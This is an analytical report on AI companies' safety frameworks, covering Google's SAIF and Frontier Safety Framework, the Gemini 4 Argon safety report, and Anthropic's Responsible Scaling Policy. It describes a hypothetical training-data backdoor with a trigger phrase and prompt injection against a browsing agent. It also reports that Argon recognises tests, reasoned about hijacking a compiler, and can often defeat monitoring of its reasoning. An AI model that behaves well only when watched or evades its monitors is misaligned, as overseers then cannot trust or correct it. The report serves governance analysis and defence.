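Google's *SAIF Risk Map* covers 15 risks and shows where each one enters a system, where people can notice it and where they can reduce it. The accompanying catalogue assigns the work of reducing each risk to "model creators", who train or develop models, to "model consumers", who build products with them, or to both.

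Suppose a bank buys a language model and fine-tunes it to detect fraud, using 50,000 customer messages that staff have labelled "fraud" or "harmless". A bribed contractor adds 200 scam messages that contain the phrase "as agreed on Tuesday" and labels them harmless. This is data poisoning, and it could create a backdoor, where the model works normally until a scammer includes the phrase. The false examples make up only 0.4% of the data, and the model's accuracy may not change at all if the bank tests it on messages without the phrase.

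According to the map, poisoned data can enter before an organisation collects it, during processing or training, or in storage. The bank could notice the problem while filtering the data, while evaluating the model, or after release when the model behaves strangely. Google makes model creators responsible for reducing this risk. The bank did not build the original model, but it trained the model further on its own data, so it would sensibly count as a creator for that step. Google lists five controls, which the bank might apply as follows:

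- **Training data sanitisation:** search for unusual patterns, such as 200 messages that share a rare phrase and a label.
- **Model and data access control:** prevent contractors from changing the approved dataset.
- **Model and data integrity management:** record a digital fingerprint of the dataset at approval, then compare it before training.
- **Model and data inventory management:** record which models used which dataset, so that staff know what to retrain.
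- **Secure-by-default tools for machine learning:** make these protections the normal settings, so that an engineer has to act to switch them off.

The fingerprint would expose a change made after approval, but not messages the contractor added earlier. The bank therefore needs several of the controls. It must also decide some things that Google leaves open in the map, including how many suspicious messages should stop the training run and who may restart it.

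A shop that puts a finished model into its app without further training would be a model consumer. Google lists no data-poisoning control for consumers, so the shop depends on its supplier to prevent poisoning. Google makes both creators and consumers responsible for preventing sensitive data disclosure, but each might assume that the other has done enough. If a model recites a patient's address, the creator could have removed the address from the training data, and the hospital using the model could have filtered the answer. Google also cites research indicating that filters for word-for-word repetition may be insufficient. For example, a filter that looks for "12 Mill Lane" could miss "number twelve, Mill Lane".

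Google's *Risk Self Assessment* is a questionnaire based on the map. A company answers questions about its practices and receives a list of relevant risks and controls. The accuracy of the list depends on the accuracy of the answers.

### Privacy rules for training data

Training a model on messages that people sent for another purpose can violate their privacy. *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data* (Muya, Novak and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tries to prevent this. Google's systems label data, and software compares the labels with machine-readable policies about permitted uses. For example, if an engineer set up a training job that included support chats labeled "troubleshooting only", the software would check the policy before the job ran. Other software monitors how data moves through Google's systems and raises an alert if someone breaks a policy.

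The timing is important because training a large model is expensive and the model may memorise its training data. Deleting the support chats a month later would not remove them from the finished model. This check is far more specific than "promoting privacy", and a policy that disallows a use can directly affect a training decision. However, the software relies on people to write the policy and label the data, so if a colleague has labelled the chats "general use", the job will pass the check.

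Public data raises a different problem, because people have not consented to each use of it and it may still contain personal details. In *Designing for privacy in an AI world*, Google calls personal data a "small but important element" of training data and emphasises that models are not databases. That is true of how models store information, but it does little to help a person whose details a model reveals. Amin, Critides and colleagues acknowledge in *Google's Approach to Protecting Privacy in the Age of AI* that certain prompts can make a model produce near-copies of some training examples.

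They consider a team that wants to train a model on public data without having it repeat personal information. The team could filter out personal details, remove items that appear fewer than a set number of times, or train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result. In its simplest form, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set of possible results S, a training procedure M must satisfy:

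P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The parameter ε (epsilon) determines how strong the protection is. Suppose a result has a 0.1% chance of occurring without Maria's record. With ε = 0.1, her record can raise that chance to about 0.11% at most. With ε = 5, the limit is about 15%. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has therefore said little about how well it protects Maria. Stronger protection usually requires more random noise in training, which can make the model less accurate.

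Amin and colleagues conclude that filtering may be the most practical choice for this team, if the team tests the filter well. They reject a single technical standard for every product, arguing that a threshold that works in one could be disastrous in another. The law sets a minimum, and product owners weigh further privacy protection against usefulness and cost. This flexibility is reasonable when products differ so much, but product owners probably also want to launch on time, which could bias their decisions against further protection.

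### User data and confidential processing

The same researchers also discuss personalising models. A model trained on many users' data may reveal one person's information to another. A team can instead supply a user's data only as context for that user's request, which keeps each user's data separate and avoids further training.

Google's Personal Intelligence feature can connect a user's data to the Gemini app or to AI Mode in Search. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), users choose whether to connect each new source, can have conversations without personalisation, and can set their activity to delete automatically. Google removed "notice and consent" from its principles a year before publishing the *Progress Report*, but still applies the idea in at least one product.

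Some requests need a larger model than a phone can run, so the phone has to send personal data to a server. Encryption protects the data on the way, but an ordinary server must decrypt it to process it, and an administrator or intruder might then be able to read it. Confidential computing addresses this by running the model inside a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't inspect. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which uses this approach for Gemini models in its cloud. Google promises that nobody except the user can see the data, not even Google itself.

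In a system of this kind, the user's device first requests proof of which software the server is running. The protected hardware provides a signed statement, a step called attestation. If the statement matches trusted software, the device sends an encrypted request that only the protected area can decrypt. The model processes the request there and returns an encrypted answer.

This replaces part of a promise about staff behaviour with a technical barrier, although users still have to trust the hardware and whoever checked the approved software. The barrier protects only what the user sends. Amin and colleagues point out that protected hardware does not stop a model from revealing something it memorised in training.

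### How launch review applies the rules to a product

Google applies these rules in its launch reviews. Before a release, staff test the model or product against the company's content and misuse policies and its security and safety frameworks, and add safeguards where they find problems. Reviewers then consider whether those safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications go through separate expert risk reviews and, in some cases, product-specific forums. The AGI Futures Council, a group of senior managers and Alphabet board members, advises on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence but does not review individual launches.

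The browsing agent in Chrome gives an idea of what reviewers have to assess. It can carry out tasks on websites for a user, so a malicious page might tell it to buy something or reveal a password. Google responded with several controls:

- A separate model reviews the agent's proposed actions and can veto those that don't match the user's request.
- The browser restricts the agent to websites and data related to the task.
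- A classifier checks each page for prompt injection while the agent is active.
- The user must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of login details.

If the classifier misses an attack and the agent tries to pay for something, the user can still refuse to confirm the payment. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork has a similar confirmation step. Google also built automated systems that attack the agent repeatedly.

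These concrete product decisions follow SAIF's guidance on limiting agents' powers. Google does not publish the proportion of attacks that succeeded or the success rate that would have prevented the launch. It reports that its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, but the 2026 report does not name any product that a review forum rejected or delayed. The total has the same limitation as Microsoft's count of reviewed products.

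### Whether SAIF can stop a launch

On the public evidence, SAIF guides engineers but cannot stop a launch on its own. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, an implementation guide for other organisations, describes SAIF's six elements as "levers" that "collectively guide" those organisations. It recommends matching protection to risk, so a medical system needs more protection than a marketing tool, but it sets no minimum score, names no approver and provides no penalty for leaving out a control. In December 2025, two Google security consultants still described the original SAIF as a "technology-agnostic, conceptual guide" in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Chuvakin, 2025), which introduces a technical paper on how cloud customers can implement the controls. The paper makes the guidance easier to follow but doesn't make it binding.

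Google can stop a project through its launch forums and the data policies it checks before training, but not through SAIF itself. A reviewer could use SAIF to identify a missing control and then refuse approval, but Google doesn't say whether a serious gap must lead to refusal. The Frontier Safety Framework also relies on SAIF to protect model weights.

SAIF has some influence outside Google. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2025) called it a "concise, actionable playbook" and placed it in the "Assess" category of its guide to new technologies, which covers those it considers worth exploring but does not go so far as to recommend adopting. Google has also given the data behind its risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group it helped found under the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's risk map is meant to give companies shared terms for describing weaknesses in AI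 systems.

That could make security claims easier to compare. The bank from the poisoning example could ask two suppliers whether they keep an inventory of training data and check it for changes, and both would understand the question the same way. But Google describes no audit or penalty attached to the shared map, so the bank would have to verify the answers itself or make the controls a condition of its contract.

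## Google DeepMind: the Frontier Safety Framework and release decisions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets conditions for releasing Google's most capable models, whereas SAIF can't stop a launch. The framework covers severe harm from frontier models and leaves other risks to the company's other safety rules. Google counts a model as frontier if its general abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models. Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework, the latest being 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

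*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced version 1.0 on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), published in February 2025, recommended security levels for the thresholds. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* also lists a deployment procedure for models that people could misuse, and an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers did not intend. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3.0 in September 2025. This version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews from external launches to large-scale internal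 use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Version 3.1 has a second, lower set of thresholds and stricter security for models that people could misuse.

### Critical Capability Levels

Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, staff trace the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and work out the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Google recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each CCL. "Uplift" in the table means the extra help a model gives an attacker.

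| Critical Capability Level | What the model does | Security level | Google's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the people who gain most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can automate their work and adapt after a theft |
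| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ | The harm is slower, and society has other defences |
| Machine-learning R&D acceleration 1 | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though much of the speed comes from the systems around a model |
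| Machine-learning R&D automation 1 | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing could soon reach far greater capabilities |

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The additional expected harm is 10,000 × 0.0002, or two deaths a year. One assessor might call that severe because the attack would be a catastrophe, while another might think two deaths a year is far from severe. Google gives no figure in the framework that would settle the disagreement.

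Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a competitor's release can't move a Google model back below a misuse threshold. In this respect, Google's misuse thresholds are firmer than Microsoft's. Google considers competitors' models later, when it decides whether it can accept the risk.

A model reaches the acceleration threshold, unlike the others, only once somebody has used it to speed up AI development. A test before internal use can't show that this has happened, so Google also looks at how fast its own research is moving. Outsiders may try harder to misuse a model than testers did, but Google doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

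#### What 2+ adds to RAND's second level

Google's level 2+ starts from SL2, which is meant to stop opportunistic criminals, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. These might include:

- a team dedicated to insider threats, with background checks for staff who have sensitive access
- checks of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
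- simulated attacks by skilled, well-funded opponents
- a search for intruders and an incident response team around the clock

SL3 should withstand insiders and organised cybercriminals, so 2+ goes part of the way from SL2 to SL3. But Google offers these measures only as examples. It also follows RAND's general goals rather than its lists of concrete controls, so even an outsider with full access to Google's security records would have trouble deciding whether the company had reached 2+.

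Google's argument for keeping biological and chemical capabilities at 2+ depends on the thief and the weapon-maker being the same person. Google reasons that someone who needs a model's help to make a weapon probably can't carry out a sophisticated theft. That may well be true, but a criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or a state could steal them and then lose control of its copy.

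### Tracked Capability Levels

In version 3.1, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". Alert thresholds give Google time to prepare before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), whereas a TCL concerns a smaller harm that could already be happening. For example, a model that helps someone poison a few people may never help anyone kill thousands, but Google could still have to act on the smaller danger.

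There are two TCLs. The CBRN level covers help that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. The other covers stealth (a model's ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (its ability to discover and use facts about the setting it runs in). A model reaches this level if its reasoning gives it enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

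Google then has to assess the risk from misalignment periodically, including from sensitive internal uses. It may accept the risk if its safeguards work, or if the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would lead to harm. So a model that could deceive its overseers may still pass if Google has good evidence that it wouldn't. That evidence is hard to get because a model that can notice a test could behave well only during tests.

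A member of the research organisation GovAI, reviewing the changes in the newsletter frontierrisk (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*), welcomed the earlier thresholds and the higher security level but found the definitions vague. Google doesn't explain how significant CBRN harm differs from severe harm, and doesn't identify the tests that would place a model at the stealth level. The second omission is more worrying, because two teams could run very different tests and both claim to have checked for that level.

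### How a model moves through the process

Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions, it first checks for a "material capability change" by comparing the new version's characteristics and general benchmark scores with those of the last fully assessed version. This lets staff detect small gains that add up over several updates. If each of ten updates raises a coding score by two points, the tenth version is 20 points above the assessed model.

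A performance gain triggers a new assessment only if Google believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) promised a further assessment after any material increase in performance, so staff now have more discretion. They may run a quick set of dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.

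If the March version needs the full "critical capability assessment", staff run early warning evaluations, tests designed around particular threats. For the cyber threshold, they might ask the model to break into a practice network. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing time that attackers would probably use. They also consider other evidence, such as outside tests and incidents involving models already on the market.

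Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level (CCL) so that a model won't cross the CCL unnoticed between assessments. The right distance depends on how quickly models improve. If a score of 80 corresponds to the CCL and models gain five points between assessments, an alert at 75 is early enough. If they start to gain 15 points, Google has to lower the alert to 65 or test more often, and it allows for both options.

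When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the CCL and write a response plan, with help from outside experts "as needed". Most plans will apply safeguards. But if the model is still far from the CCL and its risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if a test turned out to be too easy, but it would also let a team put off building safeguards. For models far from a CCL, version 3.0 suggested additional capability assessments, which are a safer response when the alert may be false.

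If the model reaches a CCL or TCL, staff develop safeguards, attack them, and assess the residual risk. In the cyber example, they might measure how often the model refuses to help and how much work it takes an attacker to get past the refusals. They can also consider how widely Google plans to release the model, how often people have attempted such attacks, and what other public models can do. Staff must also add a safety case for a CCL, but not for a TCL. Google releases the model only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk, and any material update to the safety case after release goes back for review.

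Google may skip the full assessment for small releases to trusted testers if the governance function would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a threshold. This exception is sensible because Google has to assume that a model it hasn't tested has reached a threshold.

#### Who approves the risk

Google does not identify the "appropriate governance function". In the framework's single paragraph on governance, Google calls responsibilities "clearly defined" but doesn't name anyone who holds them. As frontierrisk points out, readers can't tell who may block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. For external launches, the function is probably Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. For internal use, a research director who wants to give a model more control over experiments could be asking either an independent committee or a close colleague for permission.

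### What the acceptance rules require

Google separates deployment safeguards, such as refusal training and monitoring, from security, which protects a model's weights against theft and unauthorised changes. The table shows which of these measures Google must have in place once a model reaches a threshold.

| Type of threshold | External release | High-risk internal use | Other internal use | Further development |
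|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Safeguards and security | Security | Security | Security |
| Machine-learning research and misalignment | Safeguards and security | Safeguards and security | Security | Security |

Under the misuse rules, Google's staff could use a model that helps with severe cyberattacks before anyone has trained it to refuse. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders who might misuse it. The rules for research and misalignment are stricter because a model used only inside the company could still cause harm, either through its own actions or through its effect on the pace of AI development.

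"High-risk" internal use means work that could enable a severe threat, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. Version 3.0 covered "large scale" internal use instead. The new wording is better targeted because five engineers who let a model rewrite Google's access controls may create more risk than 50,000 employees who use it to draft emails.

Neither kind of threshold requires Google to add deployment safeguards before developing a model further. Google could therefore find during training that a model had reached the automation CCL, keep training it, and add safeguards against misalignment only before a release or a high-risk internal use. Customers can't misuse a model that is still in training, but more training could make it more dangerous, and the staff who run the training are best placed to stop it.

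Only the security condition could hold up development, and Google can meet it by reaching the recommended level, deciding that its existing security is "adequate", or deciding that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. One reason Google gives for calling security adequate is that it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. Suppose a Google model reaches the automation CCL, for which the company recommends level 4. If Google has only level 2+ security but a competitor protects a comparable model at level 2, Google could call its own protection adequate and continue training without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

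Google did tighten one phrase. Under version 3.0, it would accept the risk of a model at a misuse or research CCL "if, for example," certain conditions held. Version 3.1 drops "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements. They are still flexible, and Google doesn't say what it will do with a model that fails them, whereas Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment. Google writes of preventing models with unacceptable risk "from being deployed", which is narrower than its Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy" such a model.

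### Marginal risk and the rest of the industry

Two marginal-risk clauses let Google take account of other companies' models. When it assesses misuse, Google may accept more risk if another public model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards. It may also lower its recommended security if public models with similar abilities are less well protected. Google doesn't list competitors' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards against research and misalignment risks, probably because a competitor's unsafe model doesn't make Google's own any safer, whereas an attacker seeking to misuse a chatbot can switch to a competitor's.

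Google supports its position with an argument about collective action. It thinks some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and it emphasises that the field as a whole would have to take on level 4 security. A simple model shows how far this argument goes. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is:

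1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If Google alone spends heavily and reduces its own chance to 2%, the total falls only a little:

1 − (0.98 × 0.8⁴) ≈ 60%

If all five do the same, it falls to about 10%, so Google is right that one company achieves far less than five. The gain from acting alone would be even smaller if a thief looked for the weakest company.

The argument is much weaker when Google is ahead. If no other company has a model with the dangerous ability, Google's spending cuts the chance of a theft from 20% to 2%. Levels 3 and 4 are for models that could speed up or take over AI research, and a company that built one first would have good reason to protect it before anyone else caught up. Another problem is that if every company reasons as Google does, each can wait for the other four, and all five stay at 20%.

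The clause on safeguards also leaves room for risk creep. The fixed baseline in Google's misuse thresholds doesn't prevent this, but it at least means Google must acknowledge that its model has reached the threshold before arguing that the release adds little risk.

### Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released it without a model card. Critics said this violated promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Customers were already using the model without a card to show whether it had come near a threshold.

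Google later published a card for the preview version. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) distinguishes cards, which contain "essential information", from technical reports, and refers readers to a report on the Gemini 2.5 models that are "generally available". A company can let many people use a preview before it calls a model generally available, so a report tied to that label may be published well after the risk begins.

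Version 3.1 sets no deadline for publishing results, so it would not prevent another delay. Google "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It makes no equivalent promise to the public, and it may tell governments nothing under this clause if it believes its safeguards are sufficient.

Google published a separate report on how it had applied the framework to Gemini 3 Pro. The assessors looked for situations in which the model could plausibly give attackers meaningful help that led to severe harm, then tested whether it could give that help. According to the model card for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as quoted by the governance-analysis website ConductAtlas, both models reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL. Google wrote that it was continuing to add safeguards. The alert threshold appears to have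 worked as intended, because Google had a warning before it reached the point where it could no longer safely place a model's cyber abilities below the CCL.

### Gemini 4 Argon

That model was Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Google first gave it to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reported that Google restricted access because of the model's advanced cyber abilities and was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would get access next, after government agencies and the trusted partners had finished testing, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s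 most ambitious AI model yet*.

Before the wider release, Google wanted to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection, its monitoring for misalignment, and the isolated environments that contain the model, Hindustan Times reported in *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Meanwhile, trusted defenders and Google's internal teams were to get Argon "without cyber guardrails".

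This staged release is consistent with the framework, which lets Google treat a small audience as a reason to accept more risk and doesn't require misuse safeguards for internal use. It is also reasonable, because defenders have to find the same flaws that attackers would exploit, and a model that refuses to look for those flaws is of little use to them. But the safety of the release then depends heavily on how well Google chooses the defenders and how well they protect their accounts, because an intruder who steals one defender's login might get the unguarded model.

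Argon is the best public evidence so far that the framework's concerns have affected a release. Google said it restricted the model because of its cyber abilities, which one of the CCLs covers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Google also had the government process to consider and might have released the model to defenders first anyway.

#### The thresholds Google could not rule out

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, two weeks after the defenders' release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, contains the detailed assessment. The blogger thezvi, who quotes from the report's executive summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says it is 217 pages long.

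Google wrote that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" three thresholds: the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL as it applies to biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. This finding is cautious but ambiguous, because a model can approach a threshold without reaching it, and Google requires a safety case only when a model reaches a CCL. Google did add safeguards, and it tested how well they cover dangerous cyber and CBRN requests and resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

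Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and reported that Argon was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. That is well short of the automation CCL, which requires a model to replace a whole team. The acceleration CCL is harder for outsiders to judge, because only Google knows how fast its research was moving before.

The stealth finding is the hardest to interpret. According to thezvi, Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. Google checked for deliberate underperformance in its CBRN assessment. The blogger also quotes a passage in which Argon reasons about hijacking a compiler, the software that turns code into a working program. Argon rejects the idea because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model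 behaved well, but its reason offers little reassurance about what it would do if it thought no researcher was watching.

Google calls monitoring of the model's written reasoning one of its most effective techniques, and it avoids training Argon directly against the monitors, since that could teach the model to hide its reasoning from them. Even so, thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has an incentive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This drop in performance offers useful protection for now, because the most harmful plans would probably be hard tasks too, but the drop may shrink as models improve.

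Google went further with Argon than the framework requires. Its report on the model covers independent external tests for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks, whereas in version 3.1 of the framework Google promises only to involve outsiders where appropriate. The report also includes new, broader assessments of loss of control, research automation and the model's alignment. Google said it expanded the report because rapid progress calls for more transparency.

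Greater length did not always make the results easier to judge. The blogger thezvi complained that many scores lacked the context needed to interpret them, and that Google switched between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the comparison so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought the broad assessments would work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that only wanted to look safe. In the shorter model card, Google wrote that the results of its attack testing "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google's engineers could presumably look up those thresholds, but thezvi did not find the phrase reassuring.

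## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. The policy grew out of a mission to build AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable and safe", which is no easier to test than Google's principles. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the founding strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic would build AI carefully and publish its safety methods, and competitors would feel pressure to match it. He writes that this works best if Anthropic leads the field, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also pulls its competitors into a race for capability, and that even its own safety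 standards are "woefully inadequate".

A company with this strategy needs a rule for when not to train or deploy a model. Anthropic's first rule was that if a model had a specified capability, the corresponding protection had to be in place before the company deployed it or trained a more powerful one. Anthropic wanted the policy to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", meaning that protections would match the danger, staff would revise the rules with experience, and other companies could copy them.

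### AI Safety Levels in version 1.0

Version 1.0 modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the grades of protection for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The ASLs graded both models and the protections they needed. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it began to show an ability to act autonomously. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above vague until it could see how models developed, as TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) explains.

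The levels came with a promise to pause training if scaling outran Anthropic's ability to follow its safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

Version 1.0 also required Anthropic to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and at least every three months. The tests had to include a sixfold buffer, so that a pass would still hold for a model with six times the effective compute. For example, if a model passed at 100 units, Anthropic had to test again at 400, but the first result was supposed to hold up to 600, which left some room for error.

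After a year, Anthropic listed the cases where it had broken its own rules. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of many attempts. In one domain, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer because they couldn't reliably predict it. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is easier to believe of the three-day delay than of the weak elicitation.

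Staff could identify these breaches only because the rules were precise. Anthropic concluded that it needed better tracking but also more flexibility. In the next version, it removed the sixfold buffer and extended the three-month interval to six months.

### Separate deployment and security standards in version 2

Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024 and said it had drawn on risk management in other high-consequence industries. A capability threshold now described what a model could do, while an ASL referred only to a group of safeguards. Each ASL had a Deployment Standard to address misuse of a model and a Security Standard to address theft of its weights. Anthropic could therefore strengthen one standard without the other if a particular capability required it.

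Staff also had to start making an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, rather than relying on tests chosen in advance. Unclear evidence therefore counted against the model.

The new version was weaker in other respects. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the two texts, points out that version 1.0 had required "containment", which covered both theft of a model and a model copying itself out of the company's computers. Version 2.0 covered only security. The ability to replicate autonomously also no longer automatically triggered stronger protections, but became a "checkpoint" that prompted further evaluation.

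Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop CBRN weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. But Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

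Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that worked on every question was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. This argument supports spending more on stopping jailbreaks, but it is a weaker reason to exclude insiders, because an employee who leaked the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The timing also looks bad, since Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time eight days later.

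### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold Anthropic could not rule out

The model was Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them.

In one trial, Anthropic had volunteers draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Claude Opus 4 system card, volunteers with that model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. With Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, the ratio was about 1.7. As with the smaller effect in the imaginary volunteer trial, neither number establishes how many more people could make a working weapon, because a written plan doesn't test laboratory skill.

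Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It activated ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without concluding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. If the policy had required proof of danger, Opus 4 would probably have launched with ASL-2 protections too.

Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, and they give an idea of how the safeguards work together. Suppose a user asks how to grow a pathogen:

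1. Access controls determine which safeguards apply. A vetted laboratory might have an exemption that an ordinary customer doesn't.
2. One classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful content, checks the question. Another scores the answer while Claude is still writing it, so that it can interrupt a dangerous answer halfway.
3. A small, cheap model scans conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model for closer analysis.
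4. If a user has found a jailbreak, staff patch the weakness and retrain the classifiers on it.

The security plans included requiring several people to approve access to model weights, granting that access only temporarily, and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

This is one of the clearest cases so far of a framework changing a release. An ability seen in testing led to a specific set of controls, and Anthropic released the model with them in place. The company had been building those controls for months, so the case doesn't show what it would have done if the classifiers hadn't been ready.

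The AI research thresholds were harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower one, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, similar to the one the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced this system of thresholds and required safeguards.

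### What Anthropic promises alone in version 3

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February and presented it as a way to keep what had worked and increase transparency. The main change was to separate what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table is based on the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

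| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a substitute for one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security at about SL4 |
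| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a model with enough access and skill to make serious sabotage plausible | Publish its abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that it won't carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a catastrophe |
| Automated research: full replacement of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment tests, better internal attacks on safeguards, and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that neither leading states nor the most privileged insiders could misuse or steal the model, and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own |

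The second and third columns differ most on security. Anthropic thinks a company with a model that can automate research should probably have security at about SL4. Anthropic itself promises to complete "moonshot" security research projects, but a company could complete all of them and still be well short of SL4.

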